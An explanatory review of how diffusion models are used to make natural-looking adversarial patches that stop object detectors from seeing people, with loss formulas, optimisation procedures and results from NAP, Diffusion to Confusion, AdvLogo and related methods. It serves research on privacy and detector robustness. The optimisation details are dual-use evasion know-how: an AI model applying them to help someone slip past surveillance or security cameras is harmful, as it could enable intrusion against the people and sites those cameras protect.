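# Adversarial patches made with diffusion models

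## What is an adversarial patch, and why make one with a diffusion model?

An adversarial patch is a visible picture placed on an object or a person to make a computer vision model fail. The model is usually an object detector, a program that draws boxes around the things in an image and names them, and the patch succeeds when the detector no longer reports the person wearing it. Earlier attacks changed every pixel of an image file by an amount too small for people to notice. In a patch attack, the attacker doesn't edit the image file, but alters a sheet of paper or a T-shirt that a camera then films. The attacker therefore controls only a small part of the image, but can change that part as much as they want.

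Early patches against person detectors had bright, strange patterns that bystanders would notice. A naturalistic patch is an adversarial patch designed to look like an ordinary picture, such as a picture of a dog or a cartoon face. In 2021 researchers made such patches with a generative adversarial network (GAN), then the leading kind of image generator. Since 2023 they have also used diffusion models, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion.

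### How a detector scores a box, and how a patch lowers the score

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) introduced the patch that later work most often uses for comparison. The patch targets YOLOv2, one of a family of detectors that process the whole image in a single pass. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels becomes a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell predicts five candidate boxes, for a total of 845. Each box has a position, a size, an objectness score (the probability that it contains any object) and a probability for each class of object. The detector's confidence is the product of objectness and class probability, so a box with objectness 0.9 and person probability 0.8 scores 0.72 as a person. The detector reports only the boxes above a threshold, so to hide a person, the patch must push every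 box on that person below it.

An attacker can lower either the objectness score or the class probability. Thys and colleagues tried both on the INRIA Person images, a standard set of pedestrian photographs. With a patch of random noise, the detector still found 87.14% of the people. A patch optimised against the class probability alone lowered this to only 77.58%, one optimised against the product of the two scores to 39.31%, and one optimised against objectness alone to 26.46%. Lowering the class probability tends to make the detector classify the person as something else. One of the patches resembled a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class seemed to outscore "person". Such a patch transfers less well to a detector that has no class for teddy bears.

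Naturalistic methods nevertheless settled on the product. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, the work that the field calls NAP, minimised this detection loss:

$$L_{det} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\left[D^j_{obj}(I'_i)\,D^j_{cls}(I'_i)\right]$$

Here $I'_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ training images with the patch pasted in, $j$ runs over the detector's boxes, and the two factors are objectness and the probability of "person". Only the highest-scoring box in each image counts towards the loss. Once the optimiser has lowered that box's score below another's, the other box becomes the maximum. *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) and the later *Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues) kept the same formula, so when their patches differ from NAP's, the training objective is not the main reason.

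To compute the loss, the program first has to add the patch to each training photograph. The detector draws a box around each person, and the program pastes the current patch at a fixed place relative to each box. Yan and colleagues write the pasting as $I_{adv} = I \odot (1-M) + \delta \odot M$, where $\delta$ is the patch and $M$ is a mask with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. The patch will never look exactly like this in a real photograph, so Thys and colleagues randomly rotated each pasted copy by up to 20 degrees either way, scaled it up or down, added noise, and changed its brightness and contrast. A patch that lowers the average loss over all these copies should depend less on any one size, lighting or angle.

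All these operations have to be differentiable so that the gradient of the loss (the direction of change that increases it fastest) can be passed back through the detector and the pasting step to the patch. The detector's weights stay fixed and only the patch changes.

### AP, mAP and ASR

Most of the figures in this field are based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of people it finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a lower AP means a stronger attack. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes, so in tests that involve only people the two are equal and papers use the names interchangeably.

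Suppose four people appear in a test set. Without a patch the detector finds all four. With the patch it returns three boxes: a correct one at confidence 0.9, a false one at 0.6 and a correct one at 0.5. After the first box recall is 1/4 and precision 1. The second adds no recall. After the third, recall is 2/4 and precision 2/3. AP is the sum of each gain in recall times the precision at that point:

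$$AP = \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 41.7\%$$

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets that the detector misses, so a higher ASR means a stronger attack. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector misses two of the four people, so ASR is 50%. At a threshold of 0.55, it misses three and ASR is 75%, though neither the patch nor the AP has changed. An ASR is hard to interpret without its threshold. Thys and colleagues report a recall of 26.46% at a threshold of 0.4, which converts to an ASR of 73.54%.

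One convention affects nearly every AP in this literature. Hu and colleagues, and later Lin and colleagues, used the detector's own output on the clean images as the correct answer instead of human labels. This sets the clean AP at 100% by construction, which makes drops easy to compare across detectors of different quality. But the test leaves out anyone the detector missed without a patch, so 100% does not mean that the detector was perfect.

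The useful baseline for judging a patch is an unoptimised control, not an AP of 100%. The control is the same kind of picture in the same place, made without adversarial optimisation. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a plain grey square lowered the AP of the small detector YOLOv4-tiny to 64.74%, and a white one lowered it to 59.66%, simply by covering part of each person. An AP of 60% on that detector may therefore be due to the covering alone.

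### Why the early patches look garish, and what NAP did about it

In a pixel-optimised patch, the attack starts from random values and changes the pixels directly. Thys and colleagues added two appearance terms to their loss, one penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels (the total variation loss) and the other penalising colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Neither term measures whether the patch looks like a picture of something. Lin and colleagues point out that a patch covers only a small area, so it needs large pixel changes to have the effect that faint changes can have across a whole image. This pushes the attack towards strong patterns, and the resulting patch has saturated colours in shapes that correspond to no object.

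In NAP, Hu and colleagues searched over the inputs of a trained GAN generator instead of choosing pixels directly. A GAN has two networks trained against each other: a generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. After training, the generator $G$ maps almost any ordinary input vector $z$ to something that resembles its training pictures. Hu and colleagues drew a random $z$, made the patch $P = G(z)$, pasted it on people, computed the detection loss plus a small smoothness term, and backpropagated through the detector and generator to update $z$. With BigGAN, a generator for the thousand object classes of ImageNet, this meant adjusting 120 numbers to obtain a 128-by-128-pixel image.

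The search can still leave the region where the generator works well. The generator was trained on $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, so it produces realistic images from vectors near the origin. NAP therefore clips each component of $z$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ after every step. A smaller $\tau$ helps keep the patch realistic but restricts the attack more. The default of $\tau = 50$ was a very loose limit, since a standard normal number rarely exceeds 4 in size.

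The constraint weakened the attack. On YOLOv2, the NAP patch trained on that detector reduced AP to 12.06%, while the patch of Thys and colleagues reduced it to 2.13%. The older patch was also stronger on YOLOv4-tiny, even though it was trained on YOLOv2. It reduced AP to 3.25%, compared with 8.67% for a NAP patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny itself. Hu and colleagues think such a trade-off is inevitable. Detectors learn from huge collections of photographs to ignore naturally occurring distortions, so a more natural patch is closer to what the detector already handles. To support this, they made five patches with different limits on $z$ and had ten people rank how natural they looked. The less natural patches attacked better. The test was small, but the argument applies to any generator that replaces the GAN.

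The GAN may also limit how well the patch withstands transformations. Training under random rotation lowered AP from 13.42% to 10.16% when the patch was tested under rotation. Training under random shifts did not help (31.63%, against 30.15% without), and with all the transformations applied at once the patch barely worked, whether it had been trained under them (60.44%) or not (63.37%). Hu and colleagues suspected that the GAN's range of pictures was too limited to include one that works under all of them. They also found that people still judged real images more natural than NAP patches, and expected better GANs or "other deep generative models" to close the gap.

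### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a different kind of generator could produce high-quality images. A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual destruction of a picture by noise. Destroying it takes no learning. At each of, say, 1,000 steps, one multiplies the picture by a number slightly below 1 and adds a little Gaussian noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why the steps collapse into one formula: the multipliers combine into a single factor, and the separate noises add up to a single Gaussian. For a clean picture $x_0$ and standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, the noisy picture at step $t$ is

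$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. When it equals 0.25, the picture is scaled by 0.5 and the added noise by about 0.87. The formula lets us produce the picture at any noise level directly, without simulating the earlier steps.

Training uses that shortcut. One takes a picture, picks a step, mixes in known noise, and trains a denoising network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise from the mixture, with the squared error as its loss. A network that can predict the noise can also estimate the clean picture, by solving the formula above for $x_0$:

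$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The first estimate from pure noise is poor, so the model works gradually. It estimates the clean picture, moves to a slightly less noisy mixture, and estimates again. The original sampler adds fresh random noise at every step and needs all the steps, which made it slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) reported in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* that this sampler took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, while a GAN took less than a minute on the same graphics card.

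Their remedy was DDIM, a sampling rule that works with the same trained network. It leaves out the fresh noise and reuses the network's prediction:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The rule also allows large jumps, such as from step 1,000 to step 980, and Song and colleagues obtained good images 10 to 50 times faster. For adversarial patches, the lack of randomness matters as much as the speed. If the network and prompt stay the same, the starting noise fully determines the finished image under DDIM (*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 2026). An attacker can therefore compute how a small change in the starting noise would change the patch, as NAP does for $z$. This is harder than in NAP because the gradient has to pass through the denoising network once for every step, rather than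 through a generator once.

Most of the patch methods use Stable Diffusion, which does its noising and denoising on a latent, a compressed form of the image. An encoder compresses the picture into the latent, and a decoder turns the denoised latent back into pixels. Each step needs much less computation than it would on the full image. Stable Diffusion also takes a prompt. A text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a set of vectors, the text embedding, which the denoising network receives at each step along with the noisy latent.

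The prompt alone often steers too weakly, and classifier-free guidance strengthens it. During training the prompt is missing at random from some examples, so one network learns to denoise with a prompt and without. At generation time it makes both predictions, one from the text embedding $c$ and one from the unconditional embedding $\varnothing$, which stands for the empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

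$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With $w = 1$, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Yan and colleagues use $w = 7.5$. An older technique, classifier guidance, has a similar effect but uses the gradient of a separate classifier to push each sampling step towards the wanted class. Replacing that classifier with a detector and reversing the direction of the gradient would give something close to a patch attack.

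### Why expect better patches than from a GAN?

The argument for switching from GANs to diffusion models was based on how well each generates ordinary images. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of picture in its training data. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) reported better image quality than the best earlier generators. Their model also matched BigGAN-deep, a relative of the generator in NAP, with as few as 25 passes through the network per image, while covering more of the variety in the data. Lin and colleagues expected diffusion models to improve the quality and diversity of patches too, and to need less of the laborious tuning that earlier naturalistic methods required.

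The range of pictures a generator can make could affect a patch's attack strength as well as its looks. A wider range gives the search a better chance of finding a natural picture that fools the detector, and a text prompt can describe far more subjects than a list of ImageNet classes.

All this was an expectation, though. Image-quality benchmarks measure typical samples, and a patch is atypical by design, since the detector's gradient has pulled it away from what the model would otherwise have produced. A generator that is very good at keeping pictures ordinary might also remove whatever fools the detector. Yan and colleagues see this problem in earlier methods, including those that use diffusion. They say that constraints that keep a patch natural shrink the space of possible attacks, and that a fixed prompt such as "a dog" limits the search to one kind of picture.

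### Privacy, testing and evasion

Papers in this field give two reasons for making patches. The more common one is privacy. Lin and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both present the patch as protection against people who use detectors to monitor others without their consent. Hu and colleagues also give this reason, but add that a patch that fools the detector without making people suspicious is a security problem, and that someone should find out whether one exists. This second reason is an argument for testing safety-critical perception systems. Thys and colleagues observe that an ordinary test set contains no images designed to mislead the model. They think this is acceptable for a system that detects falls among elderly people, whom nobody is likely to attack, but not for a camera that guards a building. Earlier attacks on stop-sign detection raise the same worry about traffic.

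The same printed picture can serve either purpose or simply help someone evade detection. Thys and colleagues describe an intruder who gets past a surveillance camera by holding up a small cardboard plate. A natural-looking patch makes this threat worse, because a garish one could attract a guard's attention.

### What the methods change

*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) claims to be the first work to use a diffusion model for naturalistic patches against detectors. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* followed that December, and also uses a pretrained model that works in a compressed image space. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) sort attacks by the diffusion model's role, separating those that perturb the latent of a frozen model from those that guide its sampling. Patch attacks can usefully be divided further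 by what the detector's gradient changes.

Diffusion to Confusion alters the patch itself, partly noising and then denoising it in every round of optimisation. Methods similar to classifier guidance adjust the picture during sampling, while the model is still denoising it. AdvLogo (2024) and Diff-NAT search over the starting noise, which makes them the methods most similar to NAP. Diff-NAT also changes the embedding (the vector) for the subject word in the prompt, so a patch that began as a dog can end as another animal. BadPatch (2024) starts from a real picture, finds the noisy latent from which the model would regenerate it, and edits from there.

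## How can a detector's gradient steer a patch while it is being denoised?

Classifier guidance applies the detector's gradient at every denoising step, while the picture is still noisy. Diffusion to Confusion computes the gradient from the finished picture, then carries it back through the denoising steps to change the input to the first step.

### Diffusion to Confusion, step by step

Lin and colleagues start with a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a car" and use Stable Diffusion to turn pure noise into a picture, which becomes the initial patch. They prefer a generated picture to a photograph because it matches the prompt more closely to the model, and because the model may not have learned to reproduce an arbitrary photograph well. The weights of both Stable Diffusion and the detector stay fixed.

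Each round of optimisation then goes as follows:

1. The program mixes fresh Gaussian noise into the patch $P$, up to a chosen step $t_{start}$. Out of $T = 1{,}000$ steps, Lin and colleagues normally use step 500.
2. The network denoises the mixture with the same prompt as before. It does this in only three DDIM jumps, starting from steps 500, 334 and 168. The result is a resampled patch $P'$.
3. The program varies the brightness, contrast and noise of $P'$ and pastes it onto the people in a small batch of training photographs, usually eight.
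4. It computes the detection loss and adds a small multiple of the total variation loss.
5. It passes the gradient back through the detector, the pasting and the three denoising passes, and the optimiser changes $P$ accordingly.

In one line, the method solves

$$\min_P\; L_{det}(P') + \lambda L_{tv}(P'), \qquad P' = \mathrm{Denoise}\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t_{start}}}\,P + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t_{start}}}\,z,\; c\right)$$

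where $z$ is the fresh noise, $c$ is the prompt and $\lambda$ is 0.1. In an ordinary patch attack $P'$ would simply equal $P$. Here the network processes every change to $P$ before the detector receives it. If the optimiser adds a meaningless pattern to $P$, the noise covers much of it and the network tends to replace the rest with something that suits the prompt. The changes that lower the loss are those that still have an effect after the denoising.

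The fresh noise also makes $P'$ differ slightly from round to round, even when $P$ stays the same. Lin and colleagues think this gives the optimiser more directions to try, some of which improve the attack without spoiling the picture.

### Does the optimiser change the patch or the latent?

In the objective above and the caption of the overview diagram, the 2023 paper describes the optimiser as updating the patch, but the start of the method section has it updating "the internal latent". The two descriptions may be equivalent. Stable Diffusion works on latents, so the program has to convert the patch into one before step 1. If it keeps the patch in that form between rounds, it changes the patch by changing the latent.

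The version for ICIP 2025, an image-processing conference, is clearer on this point but describes a different procedure. In the supplement, Lin and colleagues give a short code listing in which the diffusion model turns a variable called `x_half` into the patch, and the optimiser updates `x_half`. The name suggests a latent that still contains half of the noise, but they don't explain in the supplement how they first obtain it. They use DDIM sampling without randomness, so the same `x_half` always gives the same patch.

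The same title covers two algorithms. The first stores a clean patch and adds new noise to it in every round. The second stores a noisy latent and never adds noise again, so it searches over the generator's input, much as NAP searches over $z$. The main difference from a search over pure starting noise is that a half-noised latent already contains the rough layout of a picture. The distinction between the two algorithms affects how to read the 2023 ablations (experiments that change or remove one component at a time), because Lin and colleagues attribute part of their success to the fresh noise in each round, and that explanation does not apply to the second algorithm.

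### How much noise, and does the prompt matter?

$t_{start}$ controls how much the model can redraw the patch. With $t_{start}$ below about $0.3T$, Lin and colleagues got images similar to NAP's because denoising changed the patch too little. With $t_{start}$ above about $0.7T$, training took longer and the gradient vanished.

The gradient vanishes when $t$ is close to $T$ because the patch enters the mixture only through the term $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,P$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is then close to 0. The mixture contains almost nothing of the patch, so changing the patch hardly alters the denoised picture or the detection loss. The model still produces a good-looking picture, but the attack has almost no influence on it. At the other extreme, with $t_{start} = 0$, there is no noise to remove, so the model contributes nothing.

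Lin and colleagues settled on a range from $0.4T$ to $0.6T$. To compare settings, they measured how similar each optimised patch was to its initial patch using CLIP, a model that maps pictures of similar things to similar vectors. This shows how well the patch keeps its subject recognisable but not how well it attacks, so the recommended range is partly a judgement by eye. They also varied the size of the denoising jumps and saw little effect on the patch, so they could use just three passes.

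In an ablation of the prompt, Lin and colleagues optimised a dog patch against YOLOv4-tiny with the prompt active in every round, which lowered AP to 8.45%. When they used the prompt only to generate the initial patch, AP was practically the same, at 8.21%, but the patch lost its natural look. If this holds generally, the prompt makes a patch look more natural and barely weakens the attack. However, the ablation compares only two patches on one small detector, and other researchers have had trouble with prompts. *Beyond Single Point Perturbation* (2026), a study of adversarial images made with latent diffusion models, lists external text prompts among the causes of unstable optimisation.

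### Where the classifier-guidance formula comes from

In guidance proper, the attacker runs the sampler once, from pure noise to finished picture, and adjusts the picture at each step. No stored patch is improved over many rounds. Dhariwal and Nichol used this technique to make a diffusion model produce pictures of a chosen class, and the derivation works for any property that a program can score.

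Let $y$ be the property we want, such as "shows a dog" or "fools the detector". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a noisy picture $x_t$ given $y$ is proportional to $p(x_t)\,p(y|x_t)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to $x_t$ removes the constant of proportionality:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t|y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y|x_t)$$

The first term on the right, called the score, points in the direction that increases the noisy picture's probability fastest. A trained diffusion model already provides it, because the score is approximately the predicted noise multiplied by $-1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The second term comes from a separate classifier, so we can add a new condition without retraining the diffusion model.

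The original diffusion sampler draws each less noisy picture from a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$, both of which come from the network. To apply the condition, we multiply this Gaussian by $p(y|x)^s$, where the guidance scale $s$ sets how much weight the condition has. Near $\mu$, we can replace $\log p(y|x)$ by a linear function with gradient $g$. Writing $d = x - \mu$, the logarithm of the product is, apart from constants,

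$$-\tfrac12\, d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d + s\, d^\top g \;=\; -\tfrac12\,(d - s\Sigma g)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (d - s\Sigma g) + \text{const.}$$

The right-hand side is the logarithm of another Gaussian, with the same covariance but a mean of $\mu + s\Sigma g$. Guidance therefore only shifts the mean before the sampler draws the next picture. For a single pixel with a mean of 0.20, a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 3, setting $s = 2$ moves the mean by $2 \times 0.01 \times 3 = 0.06$, to 0.26.

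### Guiding with a predictor of attack success

He, She and colleagues (2024) at Wuhan University applied this rule to patches in *A Guided Diffusion-based Approach to Natural Adversarial Patch Generation*. The paper was published in February 2024, but it belongs to the first wave of diffusion patches because they submitted it in May 2023. Their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, produces 256-by-256-pixel patches in 1,000 steps.

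He and colleagues take $y$ to be "the attack succeeds", so they need an estimate of $p(y|x_t)$ with a usable gradient. The attack success rate doesn't have one. If the detector still finds $k$ of $m$ people, the rate is $1 - k/m$. A person counts as found when the detector returns a box that overlaps the person's original box sufficiently and has high enough confidence. He and colleagues measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, and set both thresholds at 0.5. The success rate changes only when a box crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero everywhere else.

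They therefore replace each threshold with a sigmoid $\sigma$, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$p(A) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{IoU}_i - 0.5}{T_1}\right), \qquad p(B) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{score}_i - 0.5}{T_2}\right)$$

$$p(y=1\,|\,x_t) = 1 - p(A)\,p(B)$$

The temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$ control how closely each sigmoid resembles a sharp threshold. Suppose there are two people. The first person's box has an overlap of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, and the second's has an overlap of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.3. The detector finds the first person and misses the second, so the true success rate is 50%. The formula gives 66% with both temperatures at the default of 0.5, and 50% with both at 0.1.

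The formula also multiplies two averages instead of checking both conditions for each person. He and colleagues justify this by treating overlap and confidence as independent in single-pass detectors such as YOLO. If they are not independent, the estimate can be wrong at any temperature. Suppose one person has a well-placed box with low confidence and another has a badly placed box with high confidence. The detector has found neither, but with sharp thresholds the formula would give a success rate of 75%. This may not matter much for steering a picture, since the gradient still pushes towards boxes that are worse placed and less confident.

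At each step, the program pastes the current picture $x_t$ onto a batch of pedestrians, computes the gradient $g$ of $\log p(y=1|x_t)$, and shifts the sampler's mean by $s\Sigma g$. Because the pasted picture is $x_t$ itself, the gradient does not pass through the denoising network, so each step takes much less compute than a round of Diffusion to Confusion.

In the experiments, changing either setting to strengthen the attack made the patch look less natural. He and colleagues raised $s$ from 1,000 to 10,000 and asked 25 people which patches looked natural. As $s$ rose, YOLOv3's AP fell, and so did the share of people who found the patch natural. Lowering the temperatures had the same two effects. The default of $s = 2{,}000$ is a compromise between attack strength and naturalness.

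To test whether the predictor itself helps, He and colleagues also guided the sampler with NAP's detection loss instead and compared the result with a predictor-guided patch. The two patches were about equally strong on YOLOv3, with APs of 33.27% and 33.94%, but they judged the predictor-guided patch more natural. It may look more natural because the predictor spreads the gradient over every person in the batch instead of concentrating it on one box per image. However, this comparison again used only one pair of patches.

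A weakness of the method is that it uses the detector's gradient from the first denoising step. Classifier guidance originally used a classifier trained on noisy pictures, so that its gradient was informative at every noise level, but an object detector has no such training. For much of the process $x_t$ is mostly noise, and the gradient shows how to make a noisy square more effective, which may not help the finished patch. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in their attack on laser-scanner images by starting the guidance only after a set part of the denoising, when the scene already has its overall structure. They also describe the option of applying the gradient to the current estimate of the clean picture, $\hat x_0$, instead of the noisy one.

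### Why strong guidance ruins the picture

The results of He and colleagues raise the question of why more guidance makes a picture worse. One answer is simply that the pushes add up. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, describe sampling as a continuous random process and compare its behaviour with and without an adversarial push $u_t$. Under standard conditions, the divergence between the two processes is

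$$KL = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1 \lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt$$

The divergence is half the expected sum of the squared pushes, so doubling the pushes along the same path makes it four times as large. Lee and colleagues also show that the divergence limits how far the finished pictures can stray from what the model would have produced without the attack. The bound is loose, but it suggests protecting the picture by leaving out any part of the push that the attack does not need.

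They leave out the part of the push that is parallel to the score. The score points towards more probable pictures, so a push along or against it changes how probable the current picture is. A push at right angles to it changes the picture but, to a first approximation, not its probability. The score is also a negative multiple of the predicted noise, so the parallel part of the push amounts to adding or removing some of that noise. The picture then no longer has the amount of noise that the sampler's schedule assumes.

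The method, Distribution-Preserving Adversarial Control, computes the attack gradient $w$ and the score $s_t$ and subtracts the parallel part:

$$u = w - \frac{\langle w, s_t\rangle}{\langle s_t, s_t\rangle}\,s_t$$

In a two-pixel example with a gradient of $(3, 4)$ and a score of $(0, 2)$, the fraction is $8/4 = 2$ and the result is $(3, 0)$. The program then rescales $u$ to length 1 and multiplies it by a guidance scale. Like Bouras and colleagues, Lee and colleagues apply the guidance late, in the last 20% of the steps. Removing one direction only approximates the method in their theory, because the exact calculation takes too much computation for images.

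They compared this with AdvDiff, an earlier attack that uses the raw gradient. Both methods generated 1,300 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, with the goal of making an image classifier assign each picture to a particular wrong class. ASR in this experiment is the share of pictures for which that worked. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better.

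| Guidance scale | ASR, AdvDiff | FID, AdvDiff | ASR, DPAC | FID, DPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 50.1% | 35.74 |
| 1 | 100.0% | 34.98 | 97.9% | 34.58 |
| 2 | 100.0% | 34.66 | 100.0% | 33.90 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 39.90 | 99.9% | 35.09 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 69.37 | 99.6% | 44.89 |

At a scale of 10 the difference is large. AdvDiff's pictures have corrupted colours and distorted shapes, while DPAC's keep a coherent structure, although their quality also drops. At moderate scales the difference is small, with best FIDs of 34.66 and 33.90. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that 1,300 pictures are few for estimating an FID, but both methods used the same random noise, which makes the comparison fairer. At the lowest scale the projection cuts the success rate almost in half, so the part of the gradient that harms the picture also helps the attack.

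AdvDiff already fools the classifier every time at a scale of 1, so an attack on this classifier doesn't need the larger scale at which AdvDiff's pictures collapse. A patch may need stronger guidance, because it covers a small part of the scene and has to work on many people at once. In the Wuhan experiments, AP was still falling as the guidance got stronger. Patches may therefore benefit more from the projection than whole pictures do, but Lee and colleagues tested only whole images against classifiers, not patches or object detectors. They also found that the benefit can shrink against stronger classifiers.

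### Steering before the first denoising step

An attacker can steer a patch by changing only the noise that denoising starts from. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* introduces the Latent Diffusion Patch, which works this way. As in guidance, a detector's gradient steers the diffusion model, but no gradient is applied between the sampling steps.

The researchers first trained their own diffusion model on the latents of about 5,000 cat photographs. To make a patch, the program draws standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and forms the starting noise as

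$$Z_T = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$$

The program denoises and decodes $Z_T$ and computes the detection loss as usual, with extra terms for smoothness and printable colours. The optimiser then adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ rather than a particular $Z_T$.

As in NAP, the search has to stay near the standard Gaussian inputs used in training. Instead of clipping, the Latent Diffusion Patch uses a penalty that grows gradually, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the standard Gaussian:

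$$L_{kl} = \tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log\sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

(The published formula has $\mu$ in place of $\mu^2$, apparently a misprint.) The penalty is 0 when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. It rises to 2 if $\mu$ moves to 2, and to about 1.8 if $\sigma$ shrinks to 0.1 while $\mu$ stays at 0. The penalty therefore discourages the optimiser from moving far from ordinary noise and from narrowing the search to a single picture.

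In a test with printed patches, the detector drew a box around the patch and labelled it a cat. The researchers contrast this with a GAN patch that looks like a Pomeranian to people but that detectors do not recognise as a dog. The cat in their patch seems to have remained recognisable to both the detector and people after the attack. But their diffusion model has learned only cats, so a patch with another subject would require training a new model, whereas Stable Diffusion requires only a new prompt.

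## How are the starting noise and the text embeddings searched?

If the weights of Stable Diffusion stay fixed and the sampler is DDIM, three inputs determine the finished picture: the starting latent, the text embedding and the unconditional embedding. AdvLogo searches the starting latent and the unconditional embedding and keeps the prompt fixed. Diff-NAT searches the starting latent and the vector for one word of the prompt.

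### AdvLogo's hypothesis

*AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every category of picture contains an adversarial subspace. For "dog", this would be the pictures that people recognise as dogs but that make a detector fail. Most pictures of dogs lie outside this subspace, and editing pixels gradually is a poor way to reach it, because a half-way blend of two different dogs is not a natural picture of either.

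Heavy noise makes the two pictures more alike. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, the noising formula scales each picture by 0.1, so two values that differed by 1 now differ by only 0.1, and the noise hides most of that difference. A small change to the noisy latent can then lead the denoising to a different dog. Miao and colleagues therefore search at step $T$, the noisiest, where denoising begins. (They call it the last timestep because they count in the direction in which noise increases.)

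The prompt, "a dog, 8k" in the main experiments, stays fixed to keep the picture within its category. The detection loss differs from NAP's, which counts only the highest-scoring box in each image. Miao and colleagues average the squared confidence of every box:

$$L_{det} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i} M_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i} \mathrm{conf}_{i,j}^2$$

Here $M_i$ is the number of boxes in the $i$-th image. The gradient of a squared confidence is proportional to the confidence itself, so a box with confidence 0.9 gets three times the gradient of a box with confidence 0.3, but the weaker box still contributes.

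### Why change the latent's frequencies?

A Fourier transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for the strength and position of each wave. AdvLogo makes its changes to these coefficients $\tilde z_T$ rather than to the latent $z_T$ itself:

1. The program draws a random starting latent and transforms it into coefficients.
2. It converts the coefficients back into a latent, denoises this in 20 steps, pastes the resulting patch onto the people and computes the detection loss.
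3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients, using an approximation that avoids going back through all 20 steps.
4. It moves each coefficient by a fixed amount, 0.2, in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. It clips each coefficient's real and imaginary parts so that neither is more than $\delta = 30$ from its starting value, and returns to step 2.

The purpose, as in the Latent Diffusion Patch, is to keep the latent close to the Gaussian noise used in training. Miao and colleagues argue that changing a coefficient disturbs the latent's distribution less than changing the latent directly, because every coefficient depends on all the values in the latent. For a 512-by-512-pixel patch, Stable Diffusion's latent has 4 channels of 64 by 64, or 16,384 values. Changing one part of one coefficient by the full 30 changes each latent value by at most $30/16{,}384 \approx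 0.002$, while a typical latent value has a magnitude of about 1.

The attack changes all the coefficients at once, however, and then the small changes add up. A Fourier transform preserves the total size of a change, apart from a constant factor. If every real and imaginary part moves by 30, the root-mean-square change in the latent values is

$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2 + 30^2}{16{,}384}} \approx 0.33$$

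Moving every latent value directly by 0.33 would make a change of the same total size. Spreading the change over frequencies therefore restricts its pattern without making it smaller. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies in roughly equal amounts. If a direct search raised all 16,384 values by 0.33, the latent's mean would also rise by 0.33, which is 42 times the mean's standard deviation in real Gaussian noise (1/128, or about 0.008). Under AdvLogo's bound, the mean can move by only 0.002. The same limit applies to every other wave, so the search cannot put most of its change into a few large, smooth blotches that ordinary noise would almost never contain.

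Miao and colleagues support this step experimentally by showing patches from both kinds of search side by side. Those from the direct search have visibly lost quality. They don't report the attack strength of the direct patches or the bound they set for them, so the direct search may simply have moved further from ordinary noise and produced a stronger attack. They also don't measure how far either latent ended up from a Gaussian.

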